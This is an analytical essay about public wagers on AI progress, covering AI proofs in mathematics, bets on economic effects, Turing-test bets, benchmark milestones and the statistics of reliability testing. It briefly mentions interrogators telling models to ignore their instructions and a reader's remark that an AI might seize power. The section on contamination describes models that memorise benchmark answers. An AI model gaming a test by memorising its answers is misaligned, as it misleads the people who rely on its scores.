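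Litt also said in the comments that AI had to be able to do this repeatedly, although one autonomous proof of something like the Riemann hypothesis would be enough. A trader asked what "repeatable" meant. It might mean that more than one of several thousand attempts would succeed, or that a successful paper would cost at most $100,000 on average. If each attempt cost $100,000 and one in a thousand worked, the system would pass the first test, but each successful paper would cost $100 million on average. The reply in the thread favored the average-cost test.

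Litt was both a bettor and the only judge. Koch and Chalmers avoided this arrangement by having no judge, and Marcus and Brundage avoided it by agreeing to a panel. Litt reduced the conflict of interest by saying that he meant to favor Besiroglu if the situation was unclear, for example if AI wrote great papers in some parts of number theory but not in others.

### Why Litt conceded

In January 2026, Litt still judged models to be at "about the level of a contest problem," according to Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. Soon afterward, a group of mathematicians called First Proof ran a better test. They took ten lemmas from their own unreleased papers and gave AI companies a week to prove them, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. Five of OpenAI's proofs and six of Google DeepMind's appeared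 to be correct, though experts disagreed about one of DeepMind's. Because the papers were unreleased, contamination could not explain the successes. Litt said the models did better than he had expected.

In his February essay, Litt wrote that he now expected to lose the bet. Traders were less sure, and the market was still at around 50% in April. In May, OpenAI's model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points, though the problem was in discrete geometry rather than number theory. Litt was one of nine mathematicians who signed a companion paper. Another, Timothy Gowers, said he would have recommended the proof without hesitation if a human had submitted it to the *Annals*.

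On August 1, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced ten more results, and Litt conceded within days. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Litt wrote that "strictly speaking" the bet had not resolved, because nobody had yet seen an *Annals*-quality number theory paper by AI. He conceded because he had been wrong about the capabilities such a paper required.

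Litt explained the mistake to Be Giant. In 2025, models already knew far more mathematics than any person, and a human with that knowledge would have been doing excellent research. The models were not, so he concluded that they lacked other important abilities. Some of those abilities turned out to be easier to acquire than he had expected, and others were unnecessary because models could use their superhuman strengths instead.

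He had also assumed that an AI able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them, which he said was "definitely not true." He had meant the bet to stand for a larger question, whether the best models had an absolute advantage over top mathematicians. In August he still thought the models' best work covered only a small part of what mathematicians do. In September, Litt (2026) wrote in *A beginning for mathematics* that AI arguably remained weaker than people at building theories, asking questions and explaining results. But he advised universities not to reorganize around those weaknesses, because he expected models to improve faster than universities could adapt.

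Litt had no financial reason to concede early, because waiting would have cost him less on average unless he was certain to lose. If he thought he had a 95% chance of losing, for example, waiting would have cost him $700 on average (0.95 × $750 − 0.05 × $250), while conceding cost him $750. He gave up a small chance of winning to report his change of mind three and a half years before the terms required it, so his concession is good evidence of what he believed. It is weaker evidence that AI had met the terms, and he said that it had not.

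### Testing the terms against the proofs of autumn 2026

The results of the next four months would have made the bet harder to judge than either man probably expected.

| Result | Quality | Autonomy | Cost | Number theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ten results, August | High | Model found the proofs, people helped write them up | About $200 each, excluding failures | No |
| Navier–Stokes, September | Very high | Disputed | Probably over the limit | No |
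| OpenAI's manuscripts, October | Varied | Mostly one prompt per problem | Unclear | In part |
| Riemann hypothesis, November | Very high, but no readable paper | An expert guided the work | Undisclosed | Yes |

OpenAI estimated that finding all ten August solutions would cost about $2,000 at an existing model's prices. Mowshowitz objected that the estimate left out failed attempts, and an OpenAI researcher confirmed that the company had tried other major problems without success. Even so, at $200 per attempt, a system could fail 499 times for each success and still meet the $100,000 limit.

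About 10,000 AI agents worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). That work would have stayed within $100,000 only if each agent cost less than 12 cents an hour. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, did not say how much of the company's computing power he had used on the Riemann hypothesis.

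One trader had worried in advance about the bet's autonomy clause, because AI companies have a strong financial motive to present a result as autonomous when people guided the work. The dispute over Navier–Stokes raised a related problem. Willison reports that Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had worked on the subject with AI's help for almost a year and had a breakthrough on August 15. Rumors then spread among mathematicians. Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about it, while OpenAI denies having seen the work. The result counts if OpenAI's agents found the method unaided, but not if staff told them which method to try, because the bet ruled out that kind of guidance. A correct proof would not show which happened, so a judge would need the prompts and a record of the work.

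Even without such help, a model can rely heavily on what people have recently published. Litt (2026) observed in *The End of Mathematics* that some autonomous results have a "last mile" flavor because they finish a problem after deep work by others. One of the August proofs, about quantum games, started where a 2016 paper by Henry Yuen left off. That would not disqualify the proof, since human mathematicians also build on earlier papers, but "autonomous" then refers to who did the last part of the work.

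OpenAI's October release fits this clause best. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a count of 377 results, most of them from a single prompt. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on a little over 9% of them.

The Riemann proof involved much more human help. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Alpöge's announcement, in which he wrote that he chose two ideas to combine and "guided us to the right situation," after which Claude "far outpaced" him. His timeline began with a result OpenAI announced on October 6 and ended on November 16. Litt had said that an autonomous proof of the hypothesis would by itself win Besiroglu the bet. Sixteen months after Litt said such a proof was not clearly on the horizon, AI produced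 most of a proof, but it did not work autonomously.

**Quality and field.** A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is clearly important enough for the *Annals* and clearly number theory, but the bet asked for a paper. Alpöge instead released 17 million lines of Lean code, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. According to *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the code to 76,000 lines. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) provides a 265-page draft guide for human readers, but it relies on thirteen statements that it does not prove.

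Another strong candidate in the same field was a partial version of the Riemann Hypothesis, which AI had already proved, as the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) mentions in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. The hypothesis is that certain numbers, the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function, all lie on one line. Mathematicians had known only that these zeros lie less than 1/2 away from the line, and AI reduced that bound to 3/8. If a model did that by itself for under $100,000 and explained it in a readable paper, Besiroglu would have a good case on every clause except the requirement that AI can do it repeatedly. Litt intended to favor Besiroglu in unclear cases, so he would probably have had to pay by the end of November anyway.

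### Why opinion moved faster in mathematics

People could check these results without trusting the company that announced them. The day after Alpöge released his code, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent programs had checked it. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. This avoided the main difficulty in the Marcus–Brundage formalization task, which is making sure that the formal statement is the intended one, and left no room for a dispute like the one over the llama's bell in Alexander's bet.

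A mathematician with a reliable checker can also throw away a model's failed attempts, so in mathematics a capable model is often useful even if it is unreliable. Alberto similarly argues that models improved first in mathematics because developers can easily reward correct answers during training. We can therefore infer little from Litt's concession about work in which mistakes are hard to recognize.

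Mathematicians also largely agreed beforehand on which problems mattered. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argued that AI's earlier successes might have come from solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it. That objection did not apply to the Riemann hypothesis, because people had named it in advance, more often than any other problem, as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. By contrast, nobody had agreed on which pictures mattered most, so when GPT-4o succeeded on five image prompts, Marcus could respond by writing a sixth.

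These advantages helped people accept results, but not predict them. A week before the Riemann proof, Metaculus forecasters expected one around 2035. Afterward, the price of a bet that someone would resolve P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% within about a week. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve. Mowshowitz considered the jump an overreaction but thought 5% had been too low.

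Even when proofs could be checked, people disagreed about what the results meant. In August, Alpöge gave OpenAI's ten problems to Claude Fable, an Anthropic model already in public use, and it solved five within a day. Marcus mocked OpenAI for having no control group and took Fable's result as a sign that OpenAI's new model, Astra, was not a great advance. Mowshowitz agreed that OpenAI should have tested its older model on the same budget, but thought the experiment showed that Fable was better than people had realized. Both men accepted that AI had solved the problems. A proof can also show that a theorem is true without helping people understand it. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said of the Riemann proof that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*).

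Litt's background also mattered. He had been evaluating models for years, so he did not have to rely on announcements from companies he thought were exaggerating. He works in number theory, the field named in the bet, and could judge a proof's importance. He had also said in 2025 that models would probably be doing high-quality research within a couple of decades, so he had to change only his dates and his view of which abilities mattered. A skeptic who had declared such research impossible for language models would have had to revise much more, and might have found it harder to concede with $750 at stake.

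## Bets on AI's economic effects

Litt and Besiroglu left room to argue about what makes a paper good enough for the *Annals*. The writer Freddie deBoer, who expects AI to matter but not to remake human life, wanted a bet that could be settled with official statistics anyone can look up, such as the unemployment rate. In February 2026, he offered to bet Scott Alexander $5,000 that the American economy would stay "normal" for the next three years. In a passage that the economist Arnold Kling quoted in *AI and the Economy*, deBoer complained that vague terms such as AGI "let people move the goalposts endlessly."

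### DeBoer's offer

DeBoer listed 17 conditions and would win only if all of them held on February 14, 2029. The prediction market Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* reproduces the full list, which includes these:

| Measure | Limit |
|---|---|
| Unemployment | No more than 18% |
| Share of people aged 25–54 in the labor force | At least 68% |
| Jobs in any single occupational category | Down by less than 50% |
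| GDP, adjusted for inflation | From 30% below to 35% above its February 2026 level |
| Output per hour worked | Up by no more than 8% in any year or 20% over three years |
| S&P 500 share index | From 60% below to 225% above its February 2026 level |
| Jobs in professional and business services | Down by no more than 35% |
| Income share of the top 1% | Less than 35% |

Alexander turned down the three-year version. According to *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off*, he replied that his median date for AGI was in the early 2030s and that large economic effects might take a few years more, but that he was "game" to make the same bet for 2036. DeBoer did not accept the counteroffer. He saw the longer deadline as a retreat from an extravagant claim to a safer one, according to TBPN's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026). They had not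 agreed on a bet when he gave that interview on February 18, and they do not seem to have agreed on one since.

His complaint fits other people better than it fits Alexander. That month Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, predicted that AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months, well before deBoer's deadline. Alexander's forecasts were slower. In June, *My AI Opinions* (Alexander, 2026) gave a 25% chance that AI would be able to do 90% of knowledge work jobs by 2027, and a 25% chance that it would then take less than three years for AI to actually do half of them. If the two are independent, the chance of both is about 6%, and even then the change might come after February 2029, so he had little reason to accept the bet at even money.

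If the two men had moved the bet's end date to 2036, they would also have had to renegotiate its limits. Growth of 35% is 10.5% a year over three years but 3.0% a year over ten. The 20% limit on output per hour would have fallen from 6.3% a year to 1.8%, below the 2.7% growth that TBPN reports for 2025. Alexander could then have won with fairly ordinary growth over the decade.

### Seventeen ways to lose

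Most of deBoer's conditions look very safe one at a time. But if each has a 97% chance of holding, and they are independent, the chance that all 17 hold is

0.97^17 ≈ 60%

If each condition has a 99% chance of holding, deBoer has an 84% chance of winning the bet, which falls to 42% if each has a 95% chance. At even money, he would need each condition to have about a 96% chance to break even.

The conditions are not independent. A slump that pushed unemployment above 18% would probably break several other limits too, while in an uneventful three years nearly all of them would hold. Suppose there is a 5% chance of an upheaval in which each condition has a 50% chance of holding, and that otherwise each has a 99.47% chance. Each condition still has a 97% chance of holding overall, but the chance that all 17 hold rises to about 87%, because most failures would occur together in an upheaval.

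Traders seem to expect the conditions to hold or fail together. Manifold's *Will the US economy still be normal* prices the conditions separately, and a commenter there put them at 87% to 92% each. Seventeen independent conditions at 90% would all hold only 17% of the time, yet traders on the combined market gave deBoer about a 60% chance. These are play-money prices, perhaps from different dates, so the comparison is rough. Kling also gave him about 60%, setting aside one condition he thought deBoer might have been rash to include.

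That condition was the one about occupations, which stood at 71% on the separate market. DeBoer did not specify how broad an "occupational category" had to be. The Bureau of Labor Statistics divides jobs into 22 major groups and into roughly 800 detailed occupations, such as interpreters and translators. If each category independently had a 0.1% chance of losing half its jobs in three years, the chance of at least one doing so would be 55% with 800 categories and 2% with 22. *zeshen's Shortform* sides with deBoer on every condition it lists except this one. Requiring a category to have at least, say, a million jobs would have removed most of the problem.

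A recession or a war could also decide the bet, because none of the conditions requires AI to be the cause. DeBoer acknowledged this in a comment on Kling's post. Unemployment had reached 15% only about five years earlier for reasons unrelated to AI, and he found it hard to choose limits that a similar disaster would not break, so he made them very wide. But wide limits also make him less likely to lose because of AI's effects. He could collect $5,000 for predicting a normal economy even if 17% of workers were unemployed.

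### A bet on explosive growth

The economist Benjamin Moll proposed a bet in August 2026, and within two days he had agreed on terms with the philosopher William MacAskill and three other people had joined them. Under *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if US GDP per person, adjusted for inflation, grows by at least 15% within a year at any point up to the end of 2033. His side staked $60,000 against $240,000, so it breaks even if its chance of winning is 20%. Moll staked $40,000 against MacAskill's $10,000, and Andrew Ho staked the other $200,000 against $25,000 each from Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen.

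The most important clause deals with recessions. Suppose output per person falls from 100 to 85 in a deep slump and recovers to 98 a year later. That is 15.3% growth in a year, though output is still below its earlier level. The bet therefore compares output per person in each quarter with its highest level from at least a year earlier. In this example, MacAskill's side would need it to reach 115. The clause also makes it harder for his side to win if a real boom begins in a slump, since going from 85 to 115 in a year takes 35% growth.

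Other terms prevent less obvious disputes:

| Term | Problem it avoids |
|---|---|
| The result depends on one named series from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) | Each side could prefer a different measure of growth |
| Only human beings count as population | Counting AI systems as people could make output per person fall during a boom |
| If growth is between 14.5% and 15.5%, both sides wait for the BEA's third estimate | An early estimate could give the wrong answer |
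| Later revisions do not reopen a settled bet | The winner might have to return the money years afterward |
| Payments rise with consumer prices | Inflation could make the stakes trivial |

If the BEA abandons the series or the result is ambiguous, a neutral arbiter will decide, but the parties have not yet chosen one. No one holds the stakes, so neither side has to tie up money for seven years, but the winners will have to trust the losers to pay, and Ho could owe $200,000.

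In Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, Tabarrok wrote that he would side with Moll but thought the two sides had a real disagreement. The odds put the break-even probability at 20%, but this only roughly marks where the sides disagree, because MacAskill's side would collect only after growth had exploded, when an extra dollar might matter less to them. If they value a dollar in that world at half its normal worth, their break-even probability rises to 33%. For MacAskill, the value of a dollar depends on how much good it would do then, because Moll would pay his winnings to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks.

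The bet is a poor test of forecasts that fall short of explosive growth. Gad Levanon expects the economy to grow by an average of 3% to 4% a year through 2031 if there is no recession, according to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026). That would be fast for the United States, but Moll would still win easily.

### A boom, a collapse or a crash

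Bryan Caplan, a longtime defender of betting, made a bet with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky expects AI to change the world economy dramatically but does not know whether for better or worse. As Caplan explains in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky therefore wins $5,000 if world output in any year through 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise he pays $1,000, so he needs about a 17% chance of winning to break even. Quadrupling in 20 years would take average growth of 7.2% a year.

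Moll and MacAskill tied their bet to an official series, but Caplan and Karnofsky deliberately did not. They worried that statisticians might leave out what AI systems produced for their own purposes, perhaps in outer space, and agreed that such production should count. Someone must therefore estimate the true figure if the official one is wrong, and Caplan himself is the judge. Karnofsky has some protection, since he wins if Caplan finds it merely "plausible" that output crossed either limit. As with deBoer's offer, the cause does not matter, so Karnofsky would win even if a nuclear war halved world output. The stakes are void if either man dies first.

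In 2025, an AI critic named Remmelt staked $5,000 against an experienced trader's $25,000 that the AI market would crash by the end of 2026. The bet defined a crash as at least two of Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic falling short on revenue. Remmelt first put the chance at about a quarter, which gave him an expected gain of $2,500. He later lowered it to an eighth, which gave him an expected loss of $1,250, but he stood by the bet. He also regarded it as a hedge, because he planned to spend any winnings on organizing resistance to weakened AI companies.

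Remmelt has almost certainly lost the bet. He needed two of the three companies to fall short of their revenue thresholds, but a commenter calculated in early 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had already earned enough to pass theirs for both 2025 and 2026, which left only Nvidia. The trader agreed and asked for his money. The terms did not match Remmelt's prediction very well, because the bet measured revenue and he had thought a crash would most likely hit investment while subscription revenue mostly held up. The two men also agreed that AI would advance more gradually than in the *AI 2027* scenario, so they were betting on the AI business rather than on the models.

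### From reliable models to economic statistics

These bets are poor tests of whether models are reliable. Skeptics could win them even if AI had changed the economy enormously:

| Bet | An outcome in which the skeptic still wins |
|---|---|
| DeBoer's offer | Professional and business services have lost a third of their jobs by 2029 |
| Moll and MacAskill | Output per person grows by 14% a year for seven years, to 2.5 times its starting level |
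| Caplan and Karnofsky | World output in 2044 is 3.5 times its 2024 level |

Models could also become very reliable without changing the statistics much by the deadline, because companies have to learn to use them and regulators may restrict their use. Alexander calls the time between AI being able to do most knowledge work and actually doing half of it the "diffusion gap," and gives it only an even chance of being shorter than ten years. He considers regulation a very strong reason to expect a long gap. Narayanan (2026), on the other side of the debate, argued in *What will be left for us to work on?* that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

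Both men could therefore expect deBoer to win, for similar reasons, while disagreeing about the models. Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" differently from deBoer. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, applies the word to electricity and the internet, which transformed society. DeBoer argues from history that the internet and smartphones reshaped culture but left productivity growth about where it was in the mid-1990s. His argument is about economies, so it would hold even if models stopped making mistakes. Kling gave deBoer better than even odds of winning over three years but rejected his skepticism, and expected many or all of the limits to be broken within six or eight years.

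Suppose an onlooker thinks there is a 25% chance that models will be reliable enough for most knowledge work by early 2029. Suppose also that deBoer's conditions have a 75% chance of all holding if models become that reliable, and a 95% chance if they don't. If all the conditions hold, the onlooker's estimate should fall only to 21%. If any of them fails, it should rise to 63%. A deBoer win would therefore be weak evidence that models are unreliable, while a loss would be much stronger evidence that they are reliable, unless a pandemic or a shrinking minor occupation caused it.

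Unreliable models can also affect the statistics. DeBoer points out that a company may blame layoffs on AI rather than admit to bad planning, and a company that overestimates AI may cut jobs it later has to restore. The revenue that decided the crash bet shows that customers find the models worth paying for, but those models may still be unreliable. A programmer who tests every draft, for example, may gladly pay for a model that often fails.

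## Turning a claim about AI into a fair test

The economic bettors used official statistics, so they avoided most of the choices that decided the other cases, such as which model to use, how to prompt it and how to grade its work. People who test a model directly have to make those choices, and any of them can change the result even if the model stays the same.

| | Apple's puzzles | Image bet | Marcus–Brundage | Litt–Besiroglu |
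|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-in measure | Complete list of legal moves | Five image prompts | Ten tasks | Papers good enough for the *Annals* |
| Successes required | No pass mark | One image in ten, for three prompts | Varies, up to 20 papers out of 20 | "Repeatable," with no number |
| Who picks and prompts the model | Apple | Alexander picks | Left to the judges | Left open |
| Secrecy of test items | Well-known puzzles | Public for three years | New works for some tasks | Unsolved problems, so no answers to leak |
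| Cost limit | 64,000 tokens per attempt for the main models | Ten images per prompt | About $1 million and ten person-weeks | $100,000 per paper |
| Judge | A program | Gwern, if the two disagreed | A panel both accept | Litt |
| Deadline | None | Mid-2025 | End of 2027 | 2030 |

Only Apple chose its measure without an opponent. An opponent might have noticed that some of the puzzles had no solution. The bettors agreed on their measures, but these covered only part of their disagreement, as Litt later recognized.

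The success thresholds differ greatly. A model that succeeds on half its tries would almost always pass one of Alexander's prompts, but it would get 20 out of 20 papers right only about once in a million attempts. A cost limit also sets a threshold, though a less obvious one. The limit in Litt's bet covers 500 attempts at $200 each, so a model that succeeds only 0.6% of the time has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

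In the image bet, the choice of judge and the deadline both affected who won. DeBoer and Alexander never made a bet, because they could not agree on a deadline.

### Two different Turing tests

In 2002, the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. Alan Turing had proposed in 1950 that people should treat a machine as intelligent if they could not tell it from a human in written conversation. He left most of the practical details open, so Kurzweil (2002) published rules for the bet in *A wager on the Turing test*.

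Each trial has three judges, one computer and three human "foils" whom the judges do not know. Every judge chats by text with every candidate for two hours, for a total of 24 hours of interviews. The judges then say which candidates are human and rank all four from least to most human. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and its median rank must be at least as high as those of two of the foils. A committee chooses the judges and foils and writes detailed rules against cheating. Kurzweil and Kapor each control one seat, and those two members choose a third who holds a middle position.

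Even these rules do not specify how many of a session's three or more trials the computer must pass. Suppose the computer is so humanlike that the judges can only rank the candidates at random, and that each judge calls the lowest-ranked candidate a machine. Counting up from the least human, the computer's median rank will be third or fourth out of four half the time, which is always enough to pass a trial. A median rank of second will be enough another sixteenth of the time, so the computer has about a 56% chance of passing each trial. Over three trials, it will win 92% of the time if it needs one pass and 18% of the time if it needs three. The committee will have to choose how many passes to require, and if it waits until a strong candidate exists, Kurzweil's and Kapor's members will know which number favors their side.

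The tests that language models have passed were much shorter. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) reported on 1,023 games; the first results circulated in 2025. In each game, an interrogator spent up to five minutes exchanging messages with a person and an AI system at the same time, then chose which one was human. Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time.

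| | Kapor–Kurzweil | Jones and Bergen |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Two hours per candidate | Five minutes for two candidates together |
| Judges | Three, chosen by a committee | Students and paid online participants |
| Pass mark | Two judges out of three, plus the ranking | Interrogators do no better than chance |
| Who picks the computer | Kurzweil, the committee or the Long Now Foundation, which runs the bet | The researchers |

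The 73% also depended on the prompt, which told GPT-4.5 to act like an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. When the researchers gave the model only some background information and an instruction to convince the interrogator that it was human, its score fell to 36%. They had found the better prompt by trying five prompts and seven models in an earlier study. An optimist and a skeptic who each wrote their own prompt could therefore have tested the same model and reported opposite results.

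Five minutes has become the usual length for a Turing test, but Turing did not make it part of his criterion. *Who are you?* (2026) explains that his figures of five minutes and 70% belonged to a separate prediction about machines around the year 2000. The length could greatly affect the result. If a judge has a 3% chance of identifying the computer in each five-minute period, the computer has a 48% chance of going undetected for two hours. If the judge's chance is 10%, the computer's falls to 8%.

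Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 15-minute games, and interrogators picked GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time. Meta's LLaMa-3.1 was the only language model they tested at both lengths. Among online participants, its score fell from 65% to 56%, a drop that could be due to chance. Jones and Bergen suggest running tests of an hour or more, recruiting experts in AI or psychology as interrogators, and paying people for correct answers. Most interrogators made small talk, and few tested knowledge or reasoning. They were most accurate when they typed something strange or told the model to ignore its instructions. A judge in Kurzweil's test would have two hours to try both.

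A pass mark of "no better than chance" is also easier to meet in a small study, because a small sample can hide a real ability to spot the machine. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a Finnish test in which judges were right in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three, and the model met the preregistered criterion for passing. But 33 decisions are too few to tell whether such judges would be right 35% or 68% of the time in the long run. Jones and Bergen used a much larger sample. They also included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, to confirm that interrogators could recognize a weak machine, and tested whether interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human significantly more than half the time, which they did.

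Under Kurzweil's rules, a pass counts as proof of human-level intelligence. Bergen, quoted in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, thinks the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness," since the models won partly by making mistakes as people do. A headline that AI has passed the Turing test can therefore be true without Kapor owing anything. Forecasters treat the Kapor–Kurzweil version as a separate test. In October 2025, they gave AI an 85% chance of passing it before 2030, answering Barnett's (2020) question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*.

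### Benchmark scores as milestones

In April 2022, Matthew Barnett, who wrote that question, and Tamay Besiroglu offered to bet against rapid AI progress. (Three years later, Besiroglu bet on AI against Litt.) They were answering a post that put the chance of AI becoming extremely dangerous within three to seven years at more than 30%. *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* listed seven milestones and offered even odds that no more than one would happen before 2026. Barnett and Besiroglu also offered to stake $1 against $3 that no more than one would happen before 2030. One reader took each bet.

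| Milestone | What happened |
|---|---|
| Over 80% on every subject in MMLU, a test of broad knowledge | Average passed 80% by 2023, but virology was still near 60% in 2024 |
| Over 90% on MATH without a calculator | Passed, probably in late 2024 |
| Over 80% on the hardest programming problems in the APPS benchmark | Unclear |
| Gold-medal standard at the Math Olympiad | Passed in July 2025 |
| A training run costing $1 billion at cloud prices, or using 10^30 operations | Unclear |
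| A robot that reliably loads and unloads a dishwasher | Unmet in 2025 |
| Tesla's self-driving software makes under one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Unmet in 2025 |

The date for MATH is approximate. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4o scored about 51% on the benchmark's hardest problems in May 2024, and the best score is now 98%. o1 was probably the first model to pass 90% overall. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced it that September and ranked it among the top 500 American students in an Olympiad qualifier.

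Whether the training milestone has been met can depend on how cost is defined. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $500 million on all its final training runs in 2024, and Poleg's *The price of the frontier* puts the costliest single run up to July 2026 in the hundreds of millions. But Poleg's figures spread the cost of the hardware over its working life, while the bet used cloud rental prices, which are usually higher. The same run could therefore cost less than $1 billion by Poleg's method but more than that at rental prices.

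Barnett and Besiroglu would lose if two milestones were met, and the two mathematics results settled the bet by July 2025. Both had conceded long before then, Barnett in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December. Barnett wrote that he had not yet lost but very probably would, and that winning on a technicality would not be interesting.

He also came to think that most of the milestones were poor measures. When a Google model scored 50% on MATH in June 2022, he downloaded the problems for the first time and found that a large share, which he later put at about 80%, needed only a standard formula. The previous record of 6.9% had made the benchmark look hard, but it came from a version of GPT-2, a small and outdated model. He also learned that programs could pass the APPS tests without being correct, and realized that most drivers cover far more than 100,000 miles in a lifetime. The dishwashing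 robot was the only milestone he still thought was a good choice. He admitted on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* that he had not thought carefully about the milestones and that he would have predicted a loss if he had extrapolated past trends.

The scores did not settle the argument about dangerous AI either. The two sides had agreed on seven measurements, but they had not agreed that any of them was a crux. One reader said Barnett should now accept the short timelines he had bet against. Barnett did move his median date for AI that would "radically transform the human condition" from about 2070 to 2047, but he still saw a huge gap between good benchmark scores and a changed economy. In *Updating my AI timelines*, he wrote that he would weakly bet on transformative AI before 2039, barring a coordinated delay or an unrelated catastrophe. Another reader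 objected that an AI might seize power without being able to wash dishes, so the robot's failure would not have reassured anyone who held that view.

### Contamination and faulty questions

The MMLU milestone had a flaw that neither side knew about. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had experts recheck 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. In virology, 57 of the 100 contained errors, and in about a third the answer marked correct was wrong, so someone who knew virology perfectly would score about 70% at most. Leading models scored around 60% on the virology questions as published and around 90% on the ones without errors.

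A model could hardly reach 80% in virology without having memorized wrong answers, which would suggest that it had trained on the test questions. Barnett and Besiroglu had excluded results from any such model, so the milestone was almost impossible to meet. Gema and colleagues found possible signs of memorization elsewhere in MMLU. In law and formal logic, some models matched the published answers at least as often on faulty questions as on sound ones.

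A simple formula shows how far contamination can raise a score. Suppose a model has memorized a fraction c of the test and would get a fraction a right on fresh questions. Its score will be

c + (1 − c)a

A model with a true accuracy of 70% will score 80% on a test if it has memorized the answers to a third of the questions. Bettors can agree in writing to exclude contaminated results, but they can seldom enforce the rule because developers rarely publish their training data. New, unpublished questions like First Proof's avoid the problem.

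Opponents cannot check secret questions for mistakes. A third party can reduce this problem by showing both sides a random sample of the questions before the test, leaving that sample out of the test, and publishing the rest afterward. If errors are as common in the sample as in MMLU's virology questions, both sides will know before either has a result to defend.

### How many trials a reliability claim needs

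A model that makes no mistakes in a short test may still make them often. If its true failure rate is r, and the trials are independent, its chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − r)^n. The highest rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

(1 − r)^n = 0.05, so r ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the 95% upper bound. The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For small n, the exact formula gives a somewhat lower figure.

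| Clean record | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 images, as GPT-4o managed in Alexander's bet | 45% |
| 20 papers, the standard in the Marcus–Brundage bet | 14% |
| 100 trials | 3% |
| 299 trials | 1% |
| 3,000 trials | 0.1% |

Barnett and Besiroglu defined a reliable robot as one with an error rate below 1%, so a robot would need to complete 299 rounds with the dishwasher without an error to show that it qualifies. Tesla would need about 300,000 miles without a major mistake to show a rate below one per 100,000 miles.

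Suppose two sides dispute whether a model drafts legal briefs without invented cases, and they agree that this means fewer than 1% of briefs contain one. Ten perfect briefs would rule out only failure rates above about 26%, at 95% confidence. The failure rate also depends on whether they count briefs or citations. If each brief cites 20 cases and 1% of briefs contain a single invented case, 99.95% of the citations are real. An optimist could truthfully advertise that figure despite a skeptic's equally accurate warning that one brief in a hundred might get a lawyer into trouble.

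If a 299-brief test allows no failures, a system with a true failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the claimed limit, would fail it about a quarter of the time. A longer test that allows a few failures is fairer to such a system and gives the same 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%.

| Failures allowed | Briefs needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% | If it is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
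| 0 | 299 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 32% |
| 3 | 773 | 99% | 46% |

These numbers assume independent trials. A model that invents cases mainly in maritime law could produce hundreds of clean briefs on other subjects. If 300 briefs cover 30 disputes, ten on each, and results within a dispute have a correlation of 0.2, the briefs provide about as much information as 107 independent ones. The upper bound after a clean record would then be nearly 3% instead of 1%.

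### A protocol for the legal brief claim

An optimist and a skeptic could test the claim with 773 briefs, allowing three failures. They would first need to define what counts as an invented case. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* found that the model cited some mathematical works that did not exist and others that did not contain the stated result. In a brief, a program can find the first kind of error by searching a legal database, but a lawyer has to read the case to find the second. The simplest claim covers only cases that do not exist and quotations that do not appear in the case cited. The two would score separately whether a real case supports the argument.

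After the model's training has ended, a third party, such as a law school, commissions 773 unpublished disputes from practicing lawyers. The disputes cover many courts and areas of law, and each has one brief. Both sides inspect a sample of extra disputes, which the third party then discards.

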